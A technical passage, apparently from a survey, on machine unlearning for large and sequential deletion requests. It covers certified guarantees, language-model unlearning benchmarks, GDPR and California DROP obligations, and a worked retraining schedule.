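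(w_r/r)‖PX_r‖² + (w_f/s)‖PX_f − D‖² + μ‖P‖².

The columns of X_r and X_f are the layer's inputs for r retained and s forgotten tokens, and D contains the desired output changes for the forgotten tokens. The first term protects the retained data, the second enforces the forgetting, and the third keeps the change small. The settings w_r, w_f and μ determine the balance among the three terms.

The forgetting term is an average over s tokens, so each token counts for less as the forget set grows. On TOFU, Batorski and colleagues calculated how much P would change if they left out one example. The most influential example accounted for 17.3% of the size of P with 40 examples to forget, 7.9% with 120 and 4.2% with 400. An example's influence depended mostly on how many words distinctive of the forget set it contained, and hardly at all on how well the model had memorised the answer.

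These percentages measure an example's share of the update, not how much of its influence stays in the model. A smaller share does no harm if the other examples require the same change, but it can matter a lot if they do not. To see this, ignore the retained data and suppose that each example is a single token whose input has length 1. If all the inputs and desired changes are identical, the update achieves w_f/(w_f + μ) of the desired change, however many examples there are. If the inputs are all perpendicular, it achieves only

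(w_f/s) / (w_f/s + μ)

for each one. With w_f = 1 and μ = 0.01, the update achieves 99% of the shared change at any size. For unrelated examples, it achieves 71% with 40 and only 20% with 400.

The company could restore the 71% by making w_f ten times as large, but this would reduce the relative weight on the retained data and so protect it less. A large forget set is therefore harder to unlearn when each example needs its own change than when the examples reinforce one another. Real requests contain both kinds of example. In TOFU, for instance, the answers about invented authors share a style and many common words, but each author's birthplace is a separate fact.

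GROM's running time does not depend on the size of the forget set, because it samples a fixed number of tokens from the set. For very large sets, this relies on redundancy among the records, as Pal and colleagues' small samples do. The update would affect a record outside the sample only as much as that record resembles the sampled ones.

### Records that may not need unlearning

If the original model already behaves like the retrained one on some records, the company might save time by leaving them out of the unlearning step. *When unlearning is free* proposes estimating how much each record influences the model and dropping the records with very little influence before unlearning. Dropping them from both the forget set and the retain set cut running time by up to about half, while accuracy and resistance to membership inference stayed similar. Models retrained without the dropped records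 also performed well on them, which suggests that the records had contributed little.

This could let a model forget a large set of ordinary records with much less computation, but tests of average behaviour could miss a trace of a particular record, such as the tiny weight that reveals one in Guo and colleagues' linear model.

Influence scores calculated one record at a time can also miss the combined effect of deleting a group, as with the hundred sentences that state the same fact. If the training set contains two copies of the photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair", both have low scores, so a company might skip both during unlearning and leave the memorised label in the model.

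Larger requests are much more likely to include both copies. If a request takes a random fraction r of the data, it includes both copies of a given pair with probability of about r². In a training set with 1,000 such pairs, a request for 1% of the data removes 0.1 complete pairs on average, while a request for 10% removes about ten, or a hundred times as many. For sets of three copies, the larger request removes about a thousand times as many complete sets. If people with similar records ask for deletion together, even a small request can remove every copy. The company would therefore have to estimate the influence of the whole batch before deciding which records it could safely skip.

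## Is one large batch worse than many small requests?

A company that has to delete 1,000 records can remove them all in one update, or one at a time as the requests arrive. Retraining without those records gives the same model either way. A shortcut that avoids full retraining may give different results, because each update starts from the model the previous one produced. Errors can build up over many small updates, or later updates can correct them.

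### How updates weaken a guarantee

Huang and Canonne calculate how much protection a certified method can lose when a request arrives in parts. Suppose the method can remove up to m records in one update with a guarantee of ε. If the same records arrive in k separate requests, the guarantee weakens to kε after the last update. With ten updates and ε = 0.1, the guarantee becomes 1, so the factor e^ε rises from 1.11 to 2.72, and the allowance δ becomes about 16 times as large.

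Errors accumulate because each update starts from the slightly wrong model left by the previous one. After the first update, the model is within a factor of e^ε of one trained without the first group of records. Applying the same second update to both models cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the first error carries over without growing, and the second update contributes another factor of e^ε. After k updates, the model is within a factor of e^(kε) of one trained without any of the deleted records.

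The theorem covers methods that store nothing about the training data except the model, and that leave the model unchanged when a request is empty. For these methods, the guarantee weakens to kε at worst. For example, if a company trains with enough differential privacy to cover m deletions and then ignores the requests, the model is the same however the requests arrive, and the guarantee stays at ε.

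### Requests that depend on earlier models

Huang and Canonne's theorem assumes the requests are fixed, but people may decide whether to request deletion after seeing what an updated model does. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) studied such requests in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*. Citing that work, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) say in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* that the usual definition of unlearning no longer makes sense for such requests.

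Suppose a published model recognises Anna from her photographs. Her brother Ben notices and asks the company to delete his own photographs, and later Anna asks too. The company could retrain without both sets. But if Anna's photographs had never been in the training set, Ben might have left his in, so their absence is a trace of her data that remains even after retraining. A single batch reduces this problem because nobody sees a model between the first deletion and the last.

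Frequent updates also let outsiders compare successive versions of the model. If 100 customers spend €100 on average, and the 99 who remain after one deletion spend €99 on average, anyone with both figures can work out that the deleted customer spent €199, even if the company unlearned the record exactly. If the company deletes ten customers in one batch, the two averages reveal only what the ten spent in total. Benarroch and colleagues rule out such comparisons by assuming that the company withdraws each old model when it publishes a new one. The company cannot do this if people have already downloaded the old model.

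### Protecting each request separately

Most certified methods for successive requests compare the current model with one retrained without any of the records deleted so far. Matching the retrained model closely enough gets harder with each request, so the methods need increasing amounts of noise or computation.

Benarroch and colleagues propose a different comparison for people who leave independently of one another. When a customer leaves, the new model must resemble the one the company would have had if it had never held that customer's data but had made all the same earlier deletions. Each customer's guarantee remains valid after later deletions, but the separate guarantees do not combine into one covering all the deleted data.

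Benarroch and colleagues' method responds to each deletion request with a fixed number of noisy gradient steps on the retain set. For smooth, strongly convex losses, each step shrinks the difference between two versions of the model by at least a fixed factor, so the effects of old deletions and old noise fade. They prove that the noise needed for a request has a limit that depends on that request's size and level of protection, not on how many requests came before. The bound on the extra training loss also levels off as requests accumulate.

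One experiment tested a series of deletion requests on a classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 279,306 images from 2,480 writers. Each of 100 requests covered all the images from one randomly chosen writer. Accuracy was 88.4% before any deletions. Over the 100 requests, it averaged 81.0% with five gradient steps per request and 87.4% with 51. Retraining needed 200 steps.

In a separate test with 50 single-record requests, Benarroch and colleagues' method needed five steps per request to keep accuracy at about 88.5%. Descent-to-Delete, an earlier method that uses the stricter comparison, needed about 340 steps per request for similar accuracy. For Langevin Unlearning, another earlier method, the number of steps rose by 474 with each request, and from the fourth request onwards it took more computation than retraining. Much of the reduction in steps comes from the different guarantee,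 because the earlier methods have to cover all past deletions, while Benarroch and colleagues' method covers one request at a time.

Separate guarantees can fail when the requests are related. To show this, Benarroch and colleagues planted a user whose data was 16 copies of one mislabelled image. They ran the whole process 1,024 times with this user and 1,024 times without, then let an attacker inspect the final model. They measured the attacker's success as a distance μ, where telling the two cases apart is as easy as distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The certificate's limit on μ was 0.30.

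The attacker reached 0.15 when the company deleted all 16 images in one request, and 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91 when it split them over two, four and eight requests and certified each one separately. The amount of noise depends on the size of each request, so with eight requests each addition of noise had to hide only two images. For an ordinary writer, μ never exceeded 0.14, however many requests the company used.

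A company can avoid this failure by certifying related requests together, but that takes more noise. For a long sequence of equal requests, the noise has to be about 11 times as large with five steps per request and 1.6 times as large with 51 steps, based on Benarroch and colleagues' formula and the values from their digit test.

### Successive requests to language models

With common unlearning methods for language models, old errors do not tend to fade in this way. In the MUSE benchmark's news test, models lost more utility as four successive deletion requests accumulated.

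Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, studied much longer sequences. They trained language models on 600 artificial records (invented personal details, imitation research papers and code, and harmful text such as rumours), then deleted up to 300, one per request. In one test with gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, a single removal had little effect, but accuracy on both forgotten and retained records fell sharply within 25 successive requests. The single removal may have covered far fewer records than the sequence did, so this does not prove that a batch is safer.

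The table gives the paper's utility score, which is 1 when the unlearned model matches the retrained model's performance on the retained records. FIT is the paper's own method.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, 60 requests | 180 | 300 | Qwen3-14B, 60 requests | 180 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
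| NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| NPO with a penalty on changed predictions | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Utility fell in most rows as the requests accumulated, but the forget fraction also rose, from 10% of the records after 60 requests to 50% after 300. The table therefore does not separate the effect of many updates from the effect of many deletions. The decline is also not inevitable. On Llama-3-8B, utility under gradient ascent with a retain term recovered from 0.01 to 0.48, possibly because every request also included further training on the retained records.

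Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to three causes: requests that repeat the same material, unstable updates, and gradual drift of the model's parameters. Repetition matters because different records share many words. One update that averages the gradients of 32 records lowers the probability of a shared word once, while 32 separate updates with the same step size lower it 32 times.

FIT addresses each cause. It skips passages that resemble earlier requests and add little new information, chooses a gentler or more aggressive unlearning method for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. Choosing the method mattered most. Without that step, utility on Llama-3-8B after 300 requests was 0.07 instead of 0.71. Utility was 0.48 when FIT could change every layer and 0.63 when it did not skip similar passages.

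### Holding the model steady

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tried to limit the drift directly by adding a contrastive term to existing unlearning methods. This term pushes the model's internal representations of forgotten text away from those of retained text, so that later updates to one should do less damage to the other. They tested it with SimNPO on four successive MUSE news requests. The forgetting score in the table measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour towards that of the retrained model, with a maximum of 1.

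| Score | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge, SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Retained knowledge, with the contrastive term | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| Retained knowledge, with a weaker contrastive term | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| Forgetting, SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Forgetting, with the contrastive term | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

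SimNPO's score for retained knowledge fell 37% between the first request and the fourth, compared with 3% when the researchers added the contrastive term. But over the same four requests, forgetting improved with SimNPO and got worse with the contrastive term. Some of SimNPO's loss of retained knowledge may therefore result from stronger forgetting rather than repeated updates. After four requests, an overall score combining retention and forgetting was similar for both methods, at 0.460 for SimNPO and 0.489 with the contrastive term.

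With the weaker term, at 30% of full strength, the model retained as much knowledge after one request as it did with plain SimNPO, but by the third request it had lost most of it. A company that chose its settings by testing a single request would have missed this loss.

Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, replaced MUSE's small retain set with general web text. The test of successive requests used two methods, ordinary NPO and the mean teacher. Both penalised changes in the model's predictions on that text, with the mean teacher measuring change against a running average of the model's own recent weights. Klochkov reports that both methods handled the requests well, so the wider range of text probably explains more of the result than the mean teacher does.

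Results from single requests support this. NPO with the same kind of penalty scored 45.4 for utility when MUSE's developers used the benchmark's own retain set, and 50.1 when Klochkov used web text. The retrained model scored 55.0. However, a model can score well on the retained articles and still be damaged in other ways. The version of the mean teacher that Klochkov used for successive requests lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 40.0% to 31.0% after one request, while NPO lowered it only to 39.1%.

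These penalties need a reference model, which is hard to choose when requests arrive one after another. If the penalty for each request measures change from the model just before that request, it leaves out damage from earlier requests, so many small losses can add up unnoticed. Keeping the original model as the reference would prevent this, but the original still contains the deleted data. Benarroch and colleagues forbid any such hidden state, because deleted records could leak from it into later updates.

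### Small steps or fewer updates?

The Newton step favours small requests because its worst-case residual grows quadratically with batch size, but only linearly over separate deletions if the company recomputes the curvature each time. The language-model results seem to favour fewer updates. With a convex loss, a recomputed Newton step can reduce the errors already in the model and bring it closer to the retrained one, whereas gradient ascent only lowers the probability of the next record and does not correct the damage from previous updates.

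Many small Newton steps also take more computation than one large step, and the company could use that computation to take more steps on the whole batch. In the subscription example, two steps on the whole batch came closer to the retrained model than ten smaller ones, and a third gives a cancellation probability of 11.111%, which matches the retrained model's to three decimal places.

For random deletions, the error of one Newton step grows only in proportion to the number of records, so splitting the batch helps little, even without extra steps. Ten groups of 100 would each leave about a tenth of the error of one group of 1,000, and the ten errors could add up to the same total.

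Benarroch and colleagues' formulas let us compare one large batch with several small requests, given the same deletions and the same number of gradient steps. Suppose a company deletes eight groups of equal size, and each step shrinks the remaining difference by about 2%, as in their digit test. The table shows the noise needed for the same level of protection, as a multiple of the noise one group would need with no gradient steps.

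| Procedure | Total gradient steps | Noise needed |
|---|---|---|
| One batch, 5 steps | 5 | 7.2 |
| Eight requests, 5 steps each, protected together | 40 | 5.3 |
| One batch, 40 steps | 40 | 3.6 |
| Eight requests, 5 steps each, protected separately | 40 | 0.9 |

If each update gets five steps, one large batch needs more noise than eight small requests protected together. But the eight requests use 40 steps in total, and a batch given 40 steps needs about a third less noise than they do. This is because the company removes all the batch's data before the first step, whereas with separate requests the last group stays in the training set until only five steps remain. Small requests need much less noise only when each group has its own guarantee, which suits unrelated customers but not a user whose records are spread across several requests.

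The case for batches is simpler with sharded retraining, because each affected sub-model is retrained only once per batch. With 20 shards, handling 60 random requests one at a time takes 60 sub-model retrainings, while handling them together takes about 19.

No experiment described above compares one large batch with many small requests using both the same total amount of data and the same number of updates. Benarroch and colleagues' experiment with a planted user comes close. It removes the same 16 images in either one request or eight, but the eight requests received eight times as many gradient steps. In MUSE, four requests of 0.8 million tokens each total about as much as the largest single request of 3.3 million, but the stopping rule let the number of updates vary.

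Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, tested removing 10% of the CIFAR-10 images at once and removing 2% in each of five successive requests. The thesis proposes AMUN, which finds the smallest alteration to each image to be forgotten that makes the model choose a wrong label, then trains the model on the altered image with that label. This lowers the model's confidence in the original image while changing little elsewhere, which should limit drift.

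After the single 10% request, a strong membership inference attack did no better than chance at telling forgotten images from unseen ones. AMUN also did better than the other methods over the five smaller requests. But for those five requests, the thesis reports a different score, which is how much better the attack separates retained images from forgotten ones than forgotten images from unseen ones. The results therefore rank the methods within each request pattern, but they don't show whether five small requests leave more influence behind than one large one.

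## What should an organisation do that must delete data in batches?

A company that receives deletion requests every day must decide how long to let them accumulate before it updates a model. The law limits how long it can keep stored records, but is much less clear about trained models. Within that limit, the best schedule depends on how many requests arrive, who sends them and whether the company can tell which training data they cover.

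### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the GDPR requires a company to erase personal data without undue delay after a valid request. Article 12 gives it one month to tell the person what it has done, and two more if the requests are complex or numerous. A company can therefore collect requests for several weeks before processing them together, but not for a year.

California sets a fixed deletion cycle for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download deletion requests at least every 45 days from a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). They then have up to 45 days to process each list and report the result, according to *Processing DROP requests*, guidance from the state privacy agency, CalPrivacy. A request filed just after one download could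 therefore wait about 90 days. Brokers that miss the deadline may have to pay $200 per consumer per day.

Brokers must delete all non-exempt personal information about the person, including inferences such as a note that they are likely to move house. They must also tell their contractors to do the same. The guidance does not mention models trained on the records, so a broker could follow it fully and still use a model that reflects the deleted data.

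The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set or obtain it through queries. If the model is not anonymous, the GDPR can apply to it as well as to the stored records.

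This test can give a different result from a comparison with a retrained model. A model may still be slightly influenced by someone's record without revealing anything about them, and a retrained model may still reveal facts about them that it learned from other documents.

If a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can order it to erase that part of the dataset. If this is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. To decide what is proportionate, they may consider whether retraining would solve the problem, how feasible it is, and how much personal data is involved. The EDPB also lists unlearning and output filters among the safeguards that companies may adopt, which regulators should assess case by case. It does not define how completely a model must forget.

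Gradient ascent and many other unlearning methods need the forget set, so a company that uses them has to update the model before it erases the records. A company that uses the Newton step can erase the records first. The gradients of the forget and retain sets cancel at the optimum, so the company can calculate the step from the retain set alone.

### How large the requests are

Counts of DROP requests published in August 2026 vary. The advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reported in *Deletion obligations under DROP are here* that more than 300,000 Californians had signed up since January. The law firm Freshfields reported more than 345,000 requests around 7 August in *DROP is Live* (2026). Another law firm, Manatt, cited CalPrivacy for a figure of more than 450,000 people in *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. Some of the difference may reflect growth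 during the month.

450,000 is about 1.2% of California's roughly 39 million residents, more than 10,000 times the rate of one in a million that Bourtoule and colleagues cite for the right to be forgotten. One likely reason is that a single free DROP request reaches more than 500 brokers. A company that plans for the older rate could be badly unprepared if deletion requests become this easy to make.

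A broker's first download contained all the requests since January, and later ones contain only new or amended requests. If people continue to file about 2,000 requests a day, each 45-day cycle will add about 90,000, from about 0.23% of Californians. For a model trained on data about people across the United States, the forget fraction would be about nine times smaller. These are shares of people, so the share of training examples will differ if some people have more records than others.

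Copyright claims can cover much larger shares of the training data. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model trained on romance novels by members of an authors' guild, who vote to withdraw all their work. If the guild's novels were the only training data, the forget fraction would be 100%. If they were 10,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each in a general corpus of one trillion tokens, the fraction would be 0.1%.

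### Deciding which data to forget

A customer database usually shows which records belong to whom, but a company that trained on text from the web may not know which documents belong in the forget set. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reports that parts of the lyrics to "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one training corpus, including a computer program, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. A company that deleted only the official lyrics would miss most of these copies.

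Some matching text does not come from the song. About a fifth of the text of "Red Terror", by The Weeknd, matches a corpus compiled before the song came out, because the song quotes a 1910 poem. Deleting every match would remove text the songwriter has no claim to.

Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark from 4,616 songs and 50 books to test how well companies could find such data. Each request names 50 works that a model can partly reproduce. A search tool collects text to forget, and an unlearning method then updates the model. The researchers split each work into overlapping passages, give the model 100 characters at a time, and count how often it assigns a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 100 characters.

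They tested six language models with SimNPO. With three ways of searching the training data, the number of passages the models could recite fell slightly more for works that nobody had asked to remove (by an average of 23% to 26%) than for the requested works (21% to 22%).

Giving the method the exact passages used in the test reduced recitation of the requested works by 99%, but it also reduced recitation of other works by 86%. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a reasoning test fell by 38 percentage points. These changes are measured against the original model, not a retrained one, so they show suppression and side effects rather than how much the requested works still influence the model.

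The weak forgetting depends on the unlearning method as well as the search results. On three of the models, the same set of documents reduced recitation of the requested works by 10.5% with SimNPO and 98.2% with UNDIAL. UNDIAL also reduced recitation of other works by 83.5%. The comparison between search tools does not isolate search quality, because the tools returned different amounts of text, which changed the number of updates.

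People who request deletion face a similar problem, because they cannot see what a model has memorised about them. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes two resulting errors. A request may omit something the model has memorised, which then stays in the model. It may also include something the model never learned, in which case the update can damage the model for no benefit. The paper proposes prompting the model for what it has memorised and building the forget set from its answers. This should help with information that prompts can elicit, but the company would still need another test for traces that do not appear in answers.

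An organisation can avoid much of this searching by recording, before training, which person or licence each example came from. It should also plan by the number of matching documents instead of requests. If each of 50 songs appears in 147 documents, a request to delete all 50 covers 7,350 documents.

### Requests that are not random

Most unlearning tests use a randomly chosen forget set, but people may request deletion for reasons related to their data. Cianfarani and Cohen study two ways this can happen. People make adaptive requests in response to earlier deletions and model updates, and collective requests based on knowledge of the whole training set, as members of a coordinated group might.

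The simplest example has two groups of customers, each about half of the data. A model needs only one record from a group to predict correctly for all of it, so accuracy falls only if every record in a group is deleted. People can delete half the expected number of records in the dataset, which is enough to remove one group if it is slightly smaller than expected. People who coordinate know which group is small enough to remove, while individuals have to guess. For large datasets, the model's expected error rises to 18.75% after coordinated requests and 12.5% after individual ones.

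Cianfarani and Cohen also tested deletion requests on an image classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They deleted 1,000 at a time and retrained after each batch, so no error from an unlearning shortcut could affect the results. For some requests, they chose images by estimated Shapley value, which is the average amount an image adds to accuracy when combined with different subsets of the other images. The original model's accuracy was about 88%. The table shows accuracy, averaged over four trials, after they had deleted 9,000 images, or 36% of the training set.

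| How images were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| Highest Shapley value, ranked once | 81.6% |
| Highest Shapley value, ranked again after each batch | 62.7% |

For the same forget fraction, the most damaging deletion requests reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points more than random ones. Deleting images in the order of a single ranking does little damage, possibly because the ranking does not account for similar images that can replace the deleted ones. Ranking the images again after each batch shows which of the remaining ones have become important.

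These figures are for deletion requests chosen deliberately to harm the model. Cianfarani and Cohen also simulated people who ask for deletion because the model classifies their data confidently, or because a membership inference attack can detect it. These requests reduced accuracy about as much as random ones, even when the people making them adapted to earlier updates. A company should therefore not assume that privacy-motivated requests will be unusually damaging. Cianfarani and Cohen call their results a proof of concept because they used one dataset and one type of network.

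Processing all deletions in one batch would not prevent the most damaging outcome. The retrained model depends only on which records remain, so a group that knows the whole dataset could work out in advance which deletions would do the most damage. A better defence might be to collect new data similar to what was deleted, which the researchers suggest but did not test.

When they used SCRUB instead of retraining, accuracy fell little or not at all. They suggest that some approximate methods may resist adaptive requests better. But if retraining loses accuracy and SCRUB does not, SCRUB may have left some of the deleted images' influence in the model. SCRUB's additional training could also explain the difference.

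Deleting some people's data can change what a model reveals about others. Cianfarani and Cohen cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who removed the examples most vulnerable to membership inference and found that others then became more vulnerable. Someone who saw no reason to request deletion before a batch may therefore have one afterwards. An organisation should keep accepting requests after it publishes the updated model, and repeat its privacy tests on the data that remains.

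### A worked schedule

Suppose a company trains a logistic regression model with 100 weights on one record for each of its 1,000,000 customers, to predict which of them will cancel. It scales each record's features to a length of at most 1, uses a strong penalty of λ = 0.1, and wants a total guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. It receives 50 deletion requests a day, close to the average DROP rate per million Californians. The company queues these for 45 days and removes all 2,250 records with one Newton step.

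Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound on the gradient residual for this model is m²/(λ²(n − m)), where n is the number of records before the batch is removed and m is the number removed. The bound for the first batch is 507. If the company adds noise with a standard deviation of 10,000 to each component of the gradient, its removal budget is 2,280. Because the loss is a sum over a million records, this noise would typically change a customer's predicted probability by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

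| Day | Records remaining | Bound for this batch | Running total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 997,750 | 507 | 507 | Newton step |
| 90 | 995,500 | 509 | 1,016 | Newton step |
| 135 | 993,250 | 510 | 1,526 | Newton step |
| 180 | 991,000 | 511 | 2,036 | Newton step |
| 225 | 988,750 | 512 | 2,548 | Retrain |

The fifth batch would exceed the budget, so the company retrains and resets the total to zero. It has to do this about every seven and a half months.

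Waiting until the deadline uses up the budget quickly, because the worst-case bound grows with the square of the batch size. With monthly batches of 1,500, the company could make ten updates and would retrain on day 330. With weekly batches of 350, it could make about 180 updates, enough for nearly three and a half years. Recomputing the curvature every week is easy because the model has only 100 weights. The benefit of weekly batches would be much smaller if the requests were random, and the data-dependent bound would allow longer intervals in either case.

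A backlog or coordinated request can use up the budget at once. If the company had first received a backlog of 11,500 requests, similar to DROP's first seven months, the bound for one Newton step would have been about 13,400, and the company would have had to retrain immediately. If 5,000 customers left together, the bound would be about 2,500, which also exceeds the budget. The company should therefore calculate the bound before choosing a method and keep enough computing capacity for an unplanned retraining.

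This schedule needs the strong penalty, although it may reduce accuracy. With λ = 0.01, the bound for each batch would be 100 times as large, and the company would have to retrain every time. The schedule also works only for models that such bounds cover, and they don't cover deep networks.

### Retraining and output filters

For a deep network, the company could retrain at regular intervals and leave the model unchanged in between. The model in use would then still reflect all the data that people had asked the company to delete since the last retraining. If the company retrains every six months, a request waits three months on average and six at most. This would be hard to reconcile with a legal duty to remove data from the model within weeks. Retraining also cannot change copies of an old model that other people have downloaded.

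Cianfarani and Cohen describe current unlearning methods as "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments". An output filter is easier to deploy because it blocks answers about the deleted data without changing the model. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) argue that updating a language model after every request is impractical, and they describe requests as arriving in periodic rounds. Their filter groups the records in each round by topic, and a language model writes a short refusal rule for each group. When a user asks a question, the system finds the closest rules and checks whether any applies.

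Adding new rules does not alter the old ones, so the filter avoids the cumulative damage that repeated updates can cause. On TOFU, it refused at least 92.5% of questions about the forgotten authors at each of the three forget-set sizes. On questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, it refused 93% to 97%, while wrongly refusing about 3% of general-knowledge questions. These are good results for suppression, but the filter still let through up to 7.5% of the questions about forgotten authors.

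Even a perfect filter would leave the deleted data's influence in the weights. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trained a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use. A filter could stop the model from answering the questions in that dataset, but the model might still use what it learned from them to solve other problems. If a model retrained without the dataset could not solve those problems as well, the deleted data still influences the original model.

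A refusal can also reveal that a record was deleted, since a retrained model would not usually refuse. The filter may need to store information about the person to recognise questions about them. California lets data brokers keep a minimal list of identifiers to keep honouring deletion requests, but not for any other purpose. If a company releases the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

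Filtering and scheduled retraining work better together. A filter can reduce disclosure of the data while deletion requests wait, and the next scheduled retraining can remove the data's influence on the model. The organisation should not tell people that the model has forgotten their data until it has retrained the model without it.

### Finding one person in a large batch

After an update, a company that only checks whether average accuracy on the forgotten records matches that of a retrained model could miss a record that is still fully memorised. One such record can change the average by at most 0.04 percentage points in a batch of 2,250, and by at most 0.004 points in a batch of 22,500. Errors can also cancel out if the model has forgotten some people's records too strongly and others too little.

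In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between unlearning and retraining for individual images. They repeated both procedures many times and recorded each resulting model's confidence in each image's correct label. This gave each image one distribution of scores after unlearning and another after retraining. The gap is the share of the two distributions that does not overlap, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are completely separate.

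The gap limits what an attacker can learn from this score. Suppose a model is equally likely to have been unlearned or retrained, and an attacker has to guess which. If the gap is 0.10 for a forgotten image, the attacker can be right at most 55% of the time. If the gap is 0.90, the limit is 95%.

The table gives their results for SalUn on CIFAR-10. The average score is similar to the rating that Zhao and colleagues used, and a score of 1 means that average accuracy matches the retrained model's. The per-image gap averages each image's gaps when forgotten and when retained. The last column shows how often a strong membership inference attack could tell forgotten images from ones the model had never seen.

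| Forget fraction | Average score | Per-image gap | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.56 | 74% |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.76 | 83% |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 94% |

The average score hardly changes, but the per-image gap and the attack's accuracy rise sharply. A company that checked only averages would miss this large increase in the difference from a retrained model. SalUn trains on wrong labels, so some of the gap may come from damage to the model's predictions on the forgotten images rather than from their remaining influence. An attacker could use either to identify deleted records. The 20% result comes from 64 repeated tasks, compared with eight for the other sizes, so small differences between rows mean little.

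Xiao and colleagues reduce the gap by adding a method called SALA to an existing unlearning method. SALA first estimates how each image's score would be distributed if the image had been in the training data, and if it had not. During unlearning, it pushes each score towards the appropriate distribution, and stops when at least 95% of the scores are within two standard deviations of their targets.

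With SALA, the gap was between 0.09 and 0.14 at all four forget fractions, and the attack was right only about 52% of the time. Forgetting more data therefore does not have to produce gaps as large as those with SalUn.

The best version needs many extra models to estimate the distributions, which took 34 times as long as ordinary training. A faster version trains two models on different halves of the data, so that each image is missing from one model's training set, and then merges the models. This takes about as long as ordinary training, but leaves a gap of about 0.25. The company has to choose this procedure before it trains the model.

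The version without the extra models can handle a series of batches quickly. When Xiao and colleagues used it to delete 8,000 images in eight requests of 1,000, it took 461 seconds in total, including 50 to estimate the distributions, compared with 9,854 seconds for retraining after each request. With the extra models, the total was 47,715 seconds, so a company would need many more requests before that version saved time over retraining. After the eighth request, the faster version's average score was 0.965, down from 0.992 after the first, and the attack was right 57% of the time.

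SALA also has a proven upper limit on the gap, which is about 0.10 with the researchers' settings if the distributions are known exactly. In the main tests, the measured gaps were 0.14 and 0.13 on two image collections and 0.10 on text, so the limit does not always hold in practice. Estimation errors and the small number of repeated runs may explain some of the excess.

The stopping rule also doesn't check what the proof assumes. The proof assumes that each example has at least a 95% chance of landing close enough to its target, but the stopping rule checks only that 95% of the examples do so in a single run. The remaining 5%, up to 112 people in a batch of 2,250, could be people whose data is consistently hard to forget, and the proof would not cover them. The same check can identify their records, so the company could continue unlearning those records or retrain before telling these people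 that the model no longer reflects their data.
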